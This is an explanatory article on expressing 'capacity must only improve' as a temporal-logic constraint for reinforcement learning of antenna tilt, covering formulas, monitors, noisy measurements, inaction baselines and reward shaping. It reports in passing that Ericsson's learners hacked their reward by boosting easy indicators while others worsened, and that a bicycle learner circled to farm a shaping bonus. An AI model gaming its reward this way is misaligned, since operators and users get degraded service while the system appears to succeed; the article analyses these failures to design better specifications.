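# Temporal-logic constraints in reinforcement learning: requiring a performance indicator only to improve

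## The antenna-tilt problem and the claim about rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers usually state the program's goal through the reward alone. They can also state what they want with a temporal-logic constraint, which is a requirement on the whole sequence of situations the program passes through, written in a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". Such a requirement can cover the route to a good result as well as the result. For example, the operator of a mobile phone network may want a measured indicator only to improve while a learning program looks for better settings.

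### Tilting an antenna

A base station serves nearby phones through several antennas, each of which serves an area called a cell. On many stations an operator can change an antenna's downtilt, the angle of its beam below the horizontal, with a software command instead of a site visit. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of changing the tilt with three key performance indicators (KPIs), the measurements an operator uses to judge a network. Coverage is the extent to which the signal reaches its intended area. Capacity is the number of phones a cell can handle at once at a reference bit rate. Quality refers to interference, which arises when a cell's signal overshoots its own area or overlaps a neighbour's.

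A shallow tilt spreads the signal over a large area, but phones receive less power and capacity is low. A steep tilt concentrates the signal and raises capacity, but may leave holes in coverage. The right tilt for a cell also depends on the tilts of neighboring cells, because their signals interfere.

Experts traditionally wrote antenna-tuning rules by hand. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, sort the automated alternatives into analytical and heuristic search, reinforcement learning, and methods that optimise against a fast statistical approximation of the network. They criticise reinforcement learning because it can need many trials, and propose a pair of language-model agents that suggest settings and diagnose the results of a radio simulation. Reinforcement learning is therefore now one of several candidate methods, and the one for which choosing the reward is a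 central design problem.

### The problem as a learning task

In reinforcement learning, adjusting the tilt is a series of small decisions. At each step the learner observes a state, which Vannella and colleagues define as four numbers between 0 and 1: the cell's tilt, coverage, capacity and quality. It then chooses to tilt the antenna down a notch, tilt it up a notch, or leave it alone. The network moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward. Vannella and colleagues use log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²), which increases with each of the three indicators. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

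The problem is modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than the present state. In the antenna case, the tilt moves exactly as commanded, but the three indicators respond randomly, with probabilities that the learner is not given.

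In a smaller example, one cell's capacity has five levels, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and the reward at each step is the level the cell arrives at. The cell starts at level 2 and can follow two routes. On the steady route, its capacity runs 2, 2, 3 and then stays at 3. On the dipping route, it runs 2, 1, 4 and then stays at 4.

What the learner maximises is the return, the sum of rewards along a run, and usually a discounted sum:

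G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

In the five-level cell, the discount factor determines which route has the higher return. The steady route returns 2 + 3γ/(1 − γ) and the dipping route returns 1 + 4γ/(1 − γ), so they tie at γ = 0.5. The dipping route is ahead by 37 to 29 at γ = 0.9, and the steady route is ahead by 2 to 1 at γ = 0. Ericsson's work on antenna tilt has used both settings. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) used a discount factor of 0, while *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) used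 0.9. A learner with γ = 0 avoids the dip because it ignores rewards beyond the next step, not because a constraint forbids dips.

### When a high number is bad

A rule that an indicator may only improve depends on whether higher or lower values are better, which varies from paper to paper. Aumayr and colleagues use "risk KPIs", where a high value signals a high risk of insufficient coverage, capacity or quality, and they put a minus sign in front of the logarithm in the reward. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, also define coverage and capacity so that a higher value means worse performance. Nikou and colleagues calculate their capacity indicator from a congestion rate. Because capacity improves as congestion falls, applying the rule "the capacity figure must never go down" to a congestion figure would forbid every improvement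 and permit every deterioration.

Both conventions can appear in the same paper. Nikou and colleagues use a reward that falls as the coverage number rises, which makes sense only if a high number is bad, but their logical formulas use the label "covHigh" for the state the operator wants. In the five-level cell, a higher level is always better.

### Exploration

A learner that cannot predict how the network will respond has to try actions and observe their effects. Exploration means choosing an action to learn what it does, and exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best. A learner that explores too little gets stuck with the first tolerable setting it finds, but too much exploration on a working network causes dropped calls. Vannella and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the risk of degraded service had confined reinforcement learning for antenna tilt to simulators.

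That is no longer so. Ericsson's *AI* describes a trial in Málaga in which the operator MásMóvil let a learner adjust 127 cells in eight rounds over five weeks. Engineers had first trained the learner on a simulator, and it kept learning from the live results. In a Swiss trial, the operator Swisscom found its new transmission-power settings entirely on a software replica of the network and then applied them directly. A requirement on the route matters much more in the first kind of trial, where subscribers experience every intermediate setting, than in the second, where the poor settings occur only in the replica.

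### Traces and temporal operators

To state a requirement on a route, we need a record of the route, called a trace. This is the sequence of states that one run produces or, in logic, the sequence of facts that are true in those states. These facts are yes/no statements, called atomic propositions, such as "capacity is at least 3". The designer supplies a labelling function, which is a table or procedure that lists the propositions that are true in each state.

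Linear temporal logic, or LTL, builds statements about traces out of these facts. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977, and engineers have long used it to check software and chips. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, a set of benchmark tasks for learners that follow LTL instructions, credit its appeal to its unambiguous meaning and to the way large formulas build up from small ones. Besides the ordinary "not", "and" and "or", it has four main operators. Here they are applied to the two routes of the five-level cell, starting from the first state:

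| Operator | Example about capacity | Steady route: 2, 2, 3, 3, … | Dipping route: 2, 1, 4, 4, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | At the next step capacity is at least 2 | true | false |
| Always (G) | Capacity is at least 2 at every step | true | false |
| Eventually (F) | Capacity reaches 4 at some step | false | true |
| Until (U) | Capacity stays at 2 or more until it reaches 3 or more | true | false |

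"Until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually, so a cell that stayed at level 2 forever would violate the last formula. Two of the operators can be defined using the others. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

Most of the language's usefulness comes from nesting operators. "Always eventually capacity is 4" means that the cell returns to level 4 again and again, however often it leaves. LTL has no clock, but a designer can count steps by repeating "next". For example, "whenever capacity is below 2, it is back at 2 or more within five steps" can be written as "always, if capacity is below 2, then it is 2 or more at the next step, or the next next step", and so on up to five "nexts".

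### The Ericsson post of December 2020

In December 2020 Anusha Mujumdar, Kristijonas Čyras, Saurabh Singh and Aneta Vulgarakis Feljan published *Trustworthy AI*, a post on Ericsson's blog that connected the antenna problem with this logic. Their team had used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return of each action, to train learners to choose antenna tilts. The learners found policies that were optimal by the reward, partly by "hacking" it. They improved the elements of the reward that were easy to improve, and in some situations other elements took on undesirable values.

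The post gives neither the reward formula nor any figures, but the reward that Aumayr and colleagues used in the same year shows how a reward can rise while one indicator gets worse. On their scale, higher values are worse. If coverage, capacity and quality all start at 0.5, the reward is −log(1.75), or about −0.56. If a change of tilt then lowers coverage and quality to 0.1 and raises capacity to 0.8, the reward rises to −log(1.66), or about −0.51, although capacity is much worse. This can happen even when the learning works correctly, because the formula lets gains on two indicators offset a loss on the third.

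The authors proposed to write operators' requirements in LTL and leave the reward unchanged, rather than keep adjusting it until the unwanted behaviour disappears. They rejected such "excessive over-engineering" because they wanted a solution that would carry over from one operator to another, and operators want different things. In their example, operator A requires signal strength to stay within a set threshold at all times. Operator B wants throughput above 100 megabits per second but will accept a dip lasting, say, five time units, provided that coverage and capacity do not decay during it.

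They then went beyond safety limits to a requirement on the whole course of learning: "ensure that the capacity KPIs only improve during the course of a solution path". This, they wrote, would be very hard to include with classical reinforcement learning, and they asked how anyone would model a reward function containing it. Their position comes apart into three claims:

1. The rule is hard to express as a reward.
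2. Temporal logic expresses it easily.
3. Once the rule is in place, the learner can explore freely within it.

To support its claim about the difficulty with rewards, the post offers a rhetorical question and the hacking episode. The episode is weaker support than it looks, because it shows a gain in one indicator offsetting a loss in another within a single sum, whereas the capacity rule concerns one indicator at successive moments. A designer could also try penalising every fall in that indicator. The word "hard" is ambiguous too. It might mean that no reward function makes exactly the rule-abiding policies optimal, which is a mathematical question, or that a suitable reward exists but needs fresh tuning for every network, which only practice can show. Researchers in the field commonly work on the contrary assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising a summed reward. But *Learning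 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats the complaint for tasks such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, where a reward can be difficult for people to interpret and can fail to match the true objective.

The same work calls logical languages "concise and intuitive to humans", which is clearly true for operator A's threshold, since it needs only one "always" and one fact. The capacity rule is harder to express than its English wording suggests. "Capacity has improved" compares two states, whereas "capacity is at least 3" describes only one, and LTL's operators do not compare numbers. Someone has to supply facts that encode the comparison and decide whether unchanged capacity counts as an improvement.

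In practice, an operator would gain a learner that can explore freely within the rule. Nikou and colleagues, several of them from the same team, describe safety requirements as boundaries inside which the learner may be free to explore. The intended mechanism is a shield, a component that blocks actions expected to break the rule. In *AI for Zero-touch systems with a focus on trustworthiness*, a talk from the same month as the post, Vulgarakis Feljan (2020) described how engineers build an MDP from the learner's experience, a program checks it against the logical specification, and the shield blocks the actions that the check flags.

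The arrangement depends on knowing roughly what an action will do before anyone tries it, but the learner explores because it does not know this. Ericsson therefore built a simplified model in advance from operators' data and many simulator runs, keeping only the information relevant to safety. The freedom is then only as good as that model. Even with better data, a rule that capacity must never fall can prevent improvement. In the five-level cell, the rule blocks the dipping route, so the cell stays at level 3 if no other route leads to level 4.

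## What it means for an indicator only to improve

An operator who asks that capacity "only improve" could have several different rules in mind. With cₜ for the capacity level at step t, four of them are:

- **Never falls:** cₜ₊₁ ≥ cₜ at every step.
- **Rises at every step:** cₜ₊₁ > cₜ at every step.
- **Ends higher:** the last level is above the first.
- **Stays near its best:** cₜ is never more than a tolerance δ below the highest level reached so far.

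Three short runs of the five-level cell, with δ set to one level, show how far these rules differ:

| Rule | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | satisfied | broken | broken |
| Rises at every step | broken | broken | broken |
| Ends higher | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Stays near its best | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The last two rules agree on these runs but not in general. The run 2, 4, 2, 3 ends higher than it began but drops two levels below its best, and the run 2, 2, 2 stays at its best without ending higher. When δ is 0, staying within δ of the best level so far is the same as never falling. The tolerance must be measured from the best level so far, not the previous one, because a rule that allowed a fall of one level per step would allow the run 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

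Ericsson's wording covers the whole path to a solution, so a higher capacity at the end is not enough. The most plausible reading of "improve" is that capacity never falls, which we will call the "monotonicity rule". If "improve" literally meant that capacity must rise every time, a learner that finds a good setting and keeps it would violate the requirement.

### Monotone policies and improving training

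Engineers also call a policy monotone when its action moves in only one direction as one of its inputs increases. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, tested trained networks for this property in three tasks: choosing the bitrate of a video, sharing radio resources among groups of mobile users, and controlling congestion. In the video task, the chosen bitrate should not drop when the measured throughput rises and everything else stays the same. Their tool raises one input by a small amount, feeds the original and altered inputs to two copies of the same policy, and searches for a case where the action moves the wrong way by more than a tolerance.

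A policy can be monotone in its inputs and still break the rule that capacity must never fall. For example, a policy that tilts the antenna up at every step, whatever it observes, is monotone in every input because its action never changes, but it may reduce capacity to 0. Zangooei and colleagues warn that a constant policy trivially passes tests for this property. Conversely, a policy may never let capacity fall even though its actions change erratically with its inputs.

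Improvement over the course of training is also different from improvement within a run. Suppose that successive policies produce the runs 2, 1, 2, then 2, 1, 3, then 2, 1, 4. The policies are improving, but capacity falls at some point in every run. If the runs are instead 2, 3, 4, then 2, 3, 3, then 2, 2, 2, the policies are getting worse although each run obeys the rule. A policy that passes a test at one stage of training can also fail it later. Zangooei and colleagues examined copies of a video policy saved every 10,000 training steps. Violations became rarer overall, but after further training the policy failed some safety checks that it had passed earlier.

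In a live trial where the learner keeps updating, one long trace may contain actions chosen by many policies. The monotonicity rule then applies to the network's trace, regardless of which policy chose each one.

### The rule in temporal logic

The five-level cell needs four facts: capacity is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4. ("At least 0" is always true.) If pₖ stands for "capacity is at least k", the monotonicity rule is

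G(p₁ → X p₁) ∧ G(p₂ → X p₂) ∧ G(p₃ → X p₃) ∧ G(p₄ → X p₄)

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In words, whenever capacity is at level k or above, it is still at level k or above at the next step.

These four clauses all hold exactly when capacity never falls. If capacity never falls, it continues to meet every threshold it has already met, so no clause fails. If capacity falls from level k to any lower level, pₖ is true before the fall and false after it, so clause k fails. In the run 2, 1, 4, clause 2 fails at the first step. In the run 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, clause 4 fails when capacity drops from 4 to 3.

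A stricter rule would require capacity to rise at every step, with pₖ₊₁ instead of pₖ after the "next" in each clause. Capacity cannot rise above level 4, the highest of the five levels, so every run of more than four steps breaks this rule. A run that starts at level 2 can satisfy it for only two steps.

### Safety and liveness

A requirement on traces is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the requirement. The monotonicity rule is a safety property because the first fall in capacity completes a bad prefix, and the trace still contains that fall whatever capacity does afterwards.

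The form of the formula also shows that the rule is a safety property. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) states a theorem that an LTL formula is a safety property if it contains no "until" (or "eventually", which is a form of "until") after every "not" has been moved inward to apply only to individual facts. Each clause of the rule becomes "always, either not pₖ or next pₖ", which contains neither.

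No finite beginning can violate a liveness property, such as "capacity eventually reaches 4". However long a cell has been at level 2, it may still rise. The monotonicity rule has no liveness component, so a learner can obey it by never touching the tilt. An operator who asks for a capacity to "improve" probably wants more than this. In Ericsson's proposal, the reward provides the incentive to improve. An operator could also add a second requirement, such as "capacity eventually reaches 3". With a deadline, such as "within 20 steps", this requirement would become a safety property too, because 20 steps without reaching 3 would be a bad prefix.

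LTL's standard definitions assume that traces never end, but training episodes and field trials do end. The last state has no next step, so a designer has to decide whether "next p" is true or false there. *LeanLTL* (2025) defines both a strong next, which is false at the end of a trace, and a weak next, which is true there.

With the strong next, the monotonicity rule accepts only cells that stay at level 0, the worst level, for the whole run. A run that ends at level 3, for example, breaks clause 3 at its last state, because p₃ is true there and there is no later state in which it could remain true. Only a run that ends at level 0 avoids this, and if it never falls, it must have been at 0 throughout. The formula therefore rejects 2, 3, 3, 4, which it should accept. With the weak next, it gives the intended answers.

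### Comparing a number with its earlier value

The four clauses work only because the designer has divided capacity into levels, since LTL cannot compare a number with its earlier value. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022) proved a version of this limit in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. They replaced the facts of LTL with numerical conditions such as "x is greater than 5". When each condition referred to a single moment, the richer language could define only those patterns of true and false facts that ordinary LTL on finite traces could already define.

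Dividing a continuous indicator into levels loses information. If each level covers 10 megabits per second, the rule allows a fall from 29 to 21 but not one from 20.1 to 19.9. Levels still limit the total loss, because repeated small falls must eventually cross a boundary. Narrower levels reduce the error but need more clauses, about a thousand for a range of 1,000 megabits per second in steps of one.

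A designer can avoid this by computing the change in capacity since the previous step and adding it to each state as a signal, starting at 0. The rule is then "always, change is at least 0", whatever the precision. The subtraction happens outside the logic, which still only compares a number with a constant. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) builds rates of change into the logic itself and includes a version for signals measured in discrete steps.

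That work extends signal temporal logic, or STL, which adds time limits and numerical conditions to LTL. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual definition, in which a basic condition compares a function of the present values with a constant. STL, like LTL, therefore needs the change signal, but it also gives a measure of how well a run satisfies the rule. For "always, change is at least 0", this measure is the smallest change in the run, which is 0 for 2, 3, 3, 4 and −1 for 2, 1, 4.

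Some logics let a formula store the earlier value. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) introduced an operator that freezes a signal's present value for later comparison. A designer can use it to write the rule that capacity must stay near its best value so far. The formula freezes the capacity at every step and requires capacity from then on to be at least the frozen value minus δ.

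Checking formulas with frozen values can be slow. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) reports that checking a trace of 10,000 points took about three minutes for formulas with two nested frozen values, and that checking 1,000 points took about 22 minutes for formulas with three. The capacity rule needs only one frozen value, and a purpose-built program can check it by keeping a running maximum.

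The most direct solution is a logic with a term for a variable's next value. Geatti and colleagues provide one, which reduces the monotonicity rule to a single clause, "always, next capacity is at least capacity". This clause works for any number of capacity levels and for fractional values. Their next-value terms also have strong and weak forms, and the rule again needs the weak form. Winkler (2025), in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, instead compares each value with the previous one, so the difficulty arises at the first step rather than the last.

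Some questions about these languages are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether any trace satisfies a given formula. The procedure of Geatti and colleagues finds a satisfying trace if there is one but may otherwise run forever. Checking the monotonicity rule on a recorded trace is easy by comparison, as it takes one subtraction per step.

### What a monitor has to remember

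Engineers enforce a rule on a running network with a monitor, which reads the trace one state at a time and gives a verdict of true, false or undecided. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models it as a machine with finitely many internal states, a table that determines the next internal state from the current one and the new observation, and a verdict for each internal state. Such a machine exists for every safety property LTL can express, as noted in *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022).

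For the five-level cell, the monitor needs a starting state, one state per level, and a state labelled "violated". From the state for level k, a reading of k or more moves the monitor to the state for that reading. A lower reading moves it to "violated", where it stays. On the run 2, 1, 4, the monitor enters the state for level 2, then enters "violated" and remains there after the reading of 4.

The verdict is false in the "violated" state and undecided everywhere else. It is never true, because even a cell at level 4 may fall at the next step. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, which give a little more information. A run without falls is "currently satisfied", and a run with a fall is "permanently violated". The other two verdicts are "permanently satisfied" and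 "currently violated", which applies to runs that could still satisfy the constraint with the right continuation.

This monitor stores only the last level and whether a fall has occurred. In the antenna problem as Vannella and colleagues defined it, the learner already observes capacity as part of the state. The monotonicity rule then forbids transitions to a state with lower capacity, and the learner needs no extra memory to avoid them.

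Other readings of "only improve" require a monitor to store more information. To check whether capacity ends higher than it started, a monitor must store the starting level. To check whether capacity stays within δ of its best, a monitor must store the highest level so far, which can't be determined from the present state. For example, if δ is one level and capacity is now at level 3, a drop to level 2 is allowed only if capacity has never been above level 3.

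The way a designer encodes the comparison also affects how early a monitor can detect a violation. Suppose capacity must never fall and must at some point be exactly 3. After the run 2, 4, these requirements can no longer both be met, because capacity cannot return to 3 without falling. A monitor built from levels detects this immediately, since clause 4 now requires capacity to stay at 4 or above. A monitor that treats "change is at least 0" and "capacity is 3" as unrelated facts does not yet report a violation.

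Winkler and colleagues describe the same failure for a variable that must always rise and must at some point equal 2, but jumps from 0 to 3. After each observation, they rewrite the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied, and a solver checks whether it still can be. On ordinary LTL formulas, this method handled 18% more benchmark problems than precomputed monitors, which ran out of time on large formulas. The precomputed monitors were about twice as fast on the problems that both methods handled.

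### Throughput with tolerated dips

The Ericsson post presents the capacity rule as a step beyond operator B's rule, which tolerates short dips in throughput. But operator B's rule requires more memory.

Let "high" mean that throughput is above 100 megabits per second, let "hold" mean that neither coverage nor capacity is lower than at the previous step, and let F≤5 mean "at some point within the next five steps". Side by side, the two rules are:

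- **Capacity:** for each k from 1 to 4, G(pₖ → X pₖ)
- **Throughput:** G(not high → (hold ∧ F≤5 high))

The second formula requires that, at every step with low throughput, coverage and capacity have not dropped and throughput is back above 100 within five steps. This allows at most five low steps in a row. Repeated "nexts" can express "F≤5 high", so the rule stays within ordinary LTL once the labelling function supplies "hold". The rule is a safety property, since a sixth consecutive low step or a drop in coverage or capacity during a dip completes a bad prefix. If a run ends during a dip, a designer should not count it as a violation, because the deadline has not yet passed.

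The monitor for this rule has to count consecutive low steps from 0 to 5. This count is not part of the learner's state, even if throughput, coverage and capacity all are. A state with throughput at 90 therefore looks the same on the first low step as on the fifth, although after the fifth, throughput must rise back above 100 on the next step. A policy based only on this state cannot distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to add the counter to the state, as is usual when training a learner on a rule with memory.

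Writing the formula also exposes ambiguities in the English. Operator B tolerates dips as long as coverage and capacity do not "decay", which could mean that they never drop from one step to the next or never drop below their levels at the start of the dip. A capacity sequence of 3, 4, 3 during a dip violates the first reading but satisfies the second. Checking the second reading requires storing the levels from the start of the dip.

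There is also no limit on how often dips occur. Throughput could repeatedly be low for five steps and then high for one, which leaves it low five-sixths of the time. Chen and colleagues use a formula that limits the frequency of violations by requiring a system to recover from each one within α steps and then avoid another for at least β steps. If this formula applies whenever throughput is low, with α = 5 and β = 20, each dip lasts at most five steps and is followed by at least 20 steps of high throughput. The two requirements can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a car that steers sharply back into its lane recovers sooner but is more likely to overshoot and leave the lane again.

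### Noisy measurements

So far the measured capacity has equaled the true capacity. Now suppose the true capacity is constant, but each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the rule has no tolerance, each reading has a 50% chance of being lower than the previous one, so the rule raises about 25 false alarms in 50 steps.

The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. If the designer ignores any fall of less than two of these standard deviations (about 2.8σ), a flat signal breaches the tolerance 2.3% of the time. Over 50 steps, that gives 50 × 0.023, or about 1.1, expected false alarms. Roughly two runs in three contain at least one, which is enough to fail the whole run if the rule begins with "always".

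Reducing the expected number of false alarms to 0.05 requires a tolerance of about 4.4σ, which would let capacity fall a long way over several steps without any single drop triggering the alarm. Measuring the tolerance from the best reading so far prevents this, but the best of many noisy readings is usually too high. After 50 readings of a flat signal, the best is on average about 2.2σ above the true value. A tolerance of 2.8σ then puts the alarm threshold only about 0.6σ below the true value, and the next reading breaches it more than a quarter of the time.

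Averaging is a better remedy. The mean of four readings has half the error of a single reading, although the monitor then takes longer to detect a real fall. A designer can also choose a less strict logic. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) lists one, signal convolution logic, in which a condition has to hold for only a given percentage of an interval, so a few stray readings don't cause a violation.

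Noise can also affect what the learner does. In one radio-resource policy that Zangooei and colleagues tested, disturbing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 resource units to 29, out of a maximum of 30. An error far too small to trip a monitor could therefore lead to an action with large real effects.

### Falls that the learner did not cause

In the evening, growing traffic may lower a cell's capacity whether the learner tilts the antenna up, tilts it down or leaves it alone. No policy can then satisfy the monotonicity rule, and we cannot tell from the capacity trace alone whether the learner or the traffic caused the fall.

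Researchers who construct controllers automatically from logical rules deal with this by stating assumptions about the environment. The controller must satisfy the rules only if those assumptions hold. In an example from Winkler, a customer of a cloud service wants to set a resource limit today that will exceed tomorrow's demand. No choice is certain to work if demand can grow by any amount, but if the customer can assume that it grows by at most 2 units a day, any limit more than 2 units above today's demand will work.

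In the antenna problem, the strength of the constraint depends on where the assumption about traffic is placed. Under "If traffic never grows, capacity never falls", a single increase in traffic frees the learner from the rule for the entire run. Under "At every step, if traffic does not grow, capacity does not fall", the rule still applies at every step where traffic does not grow. Even this version lets the learner reduce capacity further while traffic is growing.

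An operator might therefore prefer to require that capacity is never lower than it would have been if the learner had left the tilt alone. If capacity over one evening would go from 4 to 3 to 1 in an untouched cell but goes from 4 to 3 to 2 in the learner's cell, the learner breaks the monotonicity rule even though it does better than inaction. Late at night, as traffic falls, capacity might go from 1 to 3 to 4 in an untouched cell and from 1 to 2 to 3 in the learner's, so the learner obeys the rule while doing worse than inaction.

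This requirement relates two runs, the learner's own and one in which the cell is left untouched, as the monotone policies of Zangooei and colleagues do. The run 4, 3, 2 is acceptable if the untouched cell would have fallen to 1, and unacceptable if it would have stayed at 4. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and no LTL formula about the learner's own run can express it. If each state also recorded the capacity of the untouched cell, the requirement would become an ordinary "always" rule, but in a live network the second run never happens, so someone has to estimate it with a simulator. Because traffic is random, a fair comparison also needs either averages over many runs or two simulated runs with identical traffic.

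The same choice of baseline arises in research on the side effects of learning systems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers three: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing only at the last step.

Applied to capacity, the starting-state baseline requires that capacity never fall below its initial level. This is a property of one trace, but it holds the learner responsible for drops caused by traffic. In experiments with this baseline, agents penalised for departing from the starting state interfered with changes they had not caused. An antenna learner might similarly steepen the beam as traffic grows, which would keep capacity up but leave gaps in coverage.

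The two inaction baselines differ in how they treat past mistakes. Suppose a cell's capacity would stay at level 3 if left alone, and a bad change of tilt lowers it to 2. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the learner is in breach until capacity is back at 3. If the baseline is inaction at the last step, the learner is in breach only once, because the next comparison starts from level 2 and the learner doesn't have to restore the lost capacity. However, *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that comparing with inaction since the start pushes an agent to reverse what it has done even when the reversal is itself harmful.

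*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always a safe standard either. If a neighbouring base station fails, an untouched antenna may leave many phones without service, and a learner that did equally badly would still satisfy the constraint. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions an alternative baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. For an antenna, that would mean comparing the capacity the learner achieves with what the operator's engineers would have achieved.

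## Rewarding improvement and penalising decline

A designer who wants capacity only to improve, and has nothing but the reward to work with, would probably try three additions to it. One is a bonus of 1 for every step on which capacity rises. Another is a payment equal to the change in capacity, which is negative when capacity falls. The last is a penalty of 1 for every step on which it falls. Without discounting, they add up as follows on four runs of the five-level cell:

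| Addition to the reward | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each rise | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty for each fall | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The monotonicity rule accepts the runs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3 and rejects the other two. Only the penalty separates the accepted runs from the rejected ones.

### A bonus for each rise

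The total bonus is twice as large for the sequence 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 as for 2, 3, 4, because each fall allows another rise. A learner whose only reward is this bonus therefore gets the most reward by making the indicator rise and fall repeatedly until the run ends.

In practice the designer would add the bonus b to the existing reward, which is the level the cell arrives at, and the effect depends on the size of b. Suppose a cell at level 4 can drop to 3 and return on the next step. Over those two steps, staying at 4 earns 4 + 4γ, while dropping and returning earns 3 + γ(4 + b). Oscillating is therefore better whenever γb > 1, which at γ = 0.9 means a bonus above about 1.11.

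A smaller bonus avoids the oscillation but does not enforce the rule. The steady route (2, 2, 3) and the dipping route (2, 1, 4) each rise once, at the second step. The bonus adds the same amount to both, so the dipping route stays ahead by 8 at γ = 0.9.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had the same problem when they trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that led towards the goal and not punished for the part that led away.

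Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle example to a row of states in which every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, a move forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a learner with no discounting earns more by repeating these moves forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the two moves total −2, as they did originally.

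### Paying for the change

Charging for falls at the same rate as paying for rises gives the signed change. Over a run of T steps it adds up to

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_T − c_{T−1}) = c_T − c₀

When the reward at each step is the signed change in the indicator, the rewards form a telescoping sum. Every level between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last level minus the first. This removes the incentive to oscillate, but it also means that a temporary dip carries no net penalty. For example, the sequences 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4 both earn 2. The signed change therefore rewards the "ends higher" reading of "only improve".

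With discounting, a fall and an equal recovery no longer cancel exactly, because the fall counts for slightly more than a recovery one step later. The signed change still does not favour the steady route. If G is the original return, the discounted sum of the levels reached, and c₀ is the starting level, then the discounted sum of the changes over an endless run is G − (c₀ + γG), or (1 − γ)G − c₀. Runs from the same starting level share c₀, so the signed change ranks them exactly as the original reward did. At γ = 0.9 it gives the dipping route 1.7 and the steady route 0.9. A designer can add it to the original reward in any proportion without changing which route is best.

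### Potential-based shaping

With one small correction, the signed change becomes an instance of a general method. Reward shaping means adding extra reward to guide a learner. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, may lead the learner to a policy that is not optimal for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

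The first half of the theorem follows from another telescoping sum. Over T steps, the discounted total of the shaping terms is

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ [γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The learner's choices have no influence on this amount. Neither does chance, because the equation holds for every single run. If the potential is the capacity level, both routes of the five-level cell lose exactly 2 at γ = 0.9, so their returns go from 37 and 29 to 35 and 27. As Klassen points out, the shift is the same for every policy from a given state, so the second-best policy also stays second best. When runs can end, the designer has to give every final state the same potential, usually 0. Otherwise the leftover term favours some endings over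 others.

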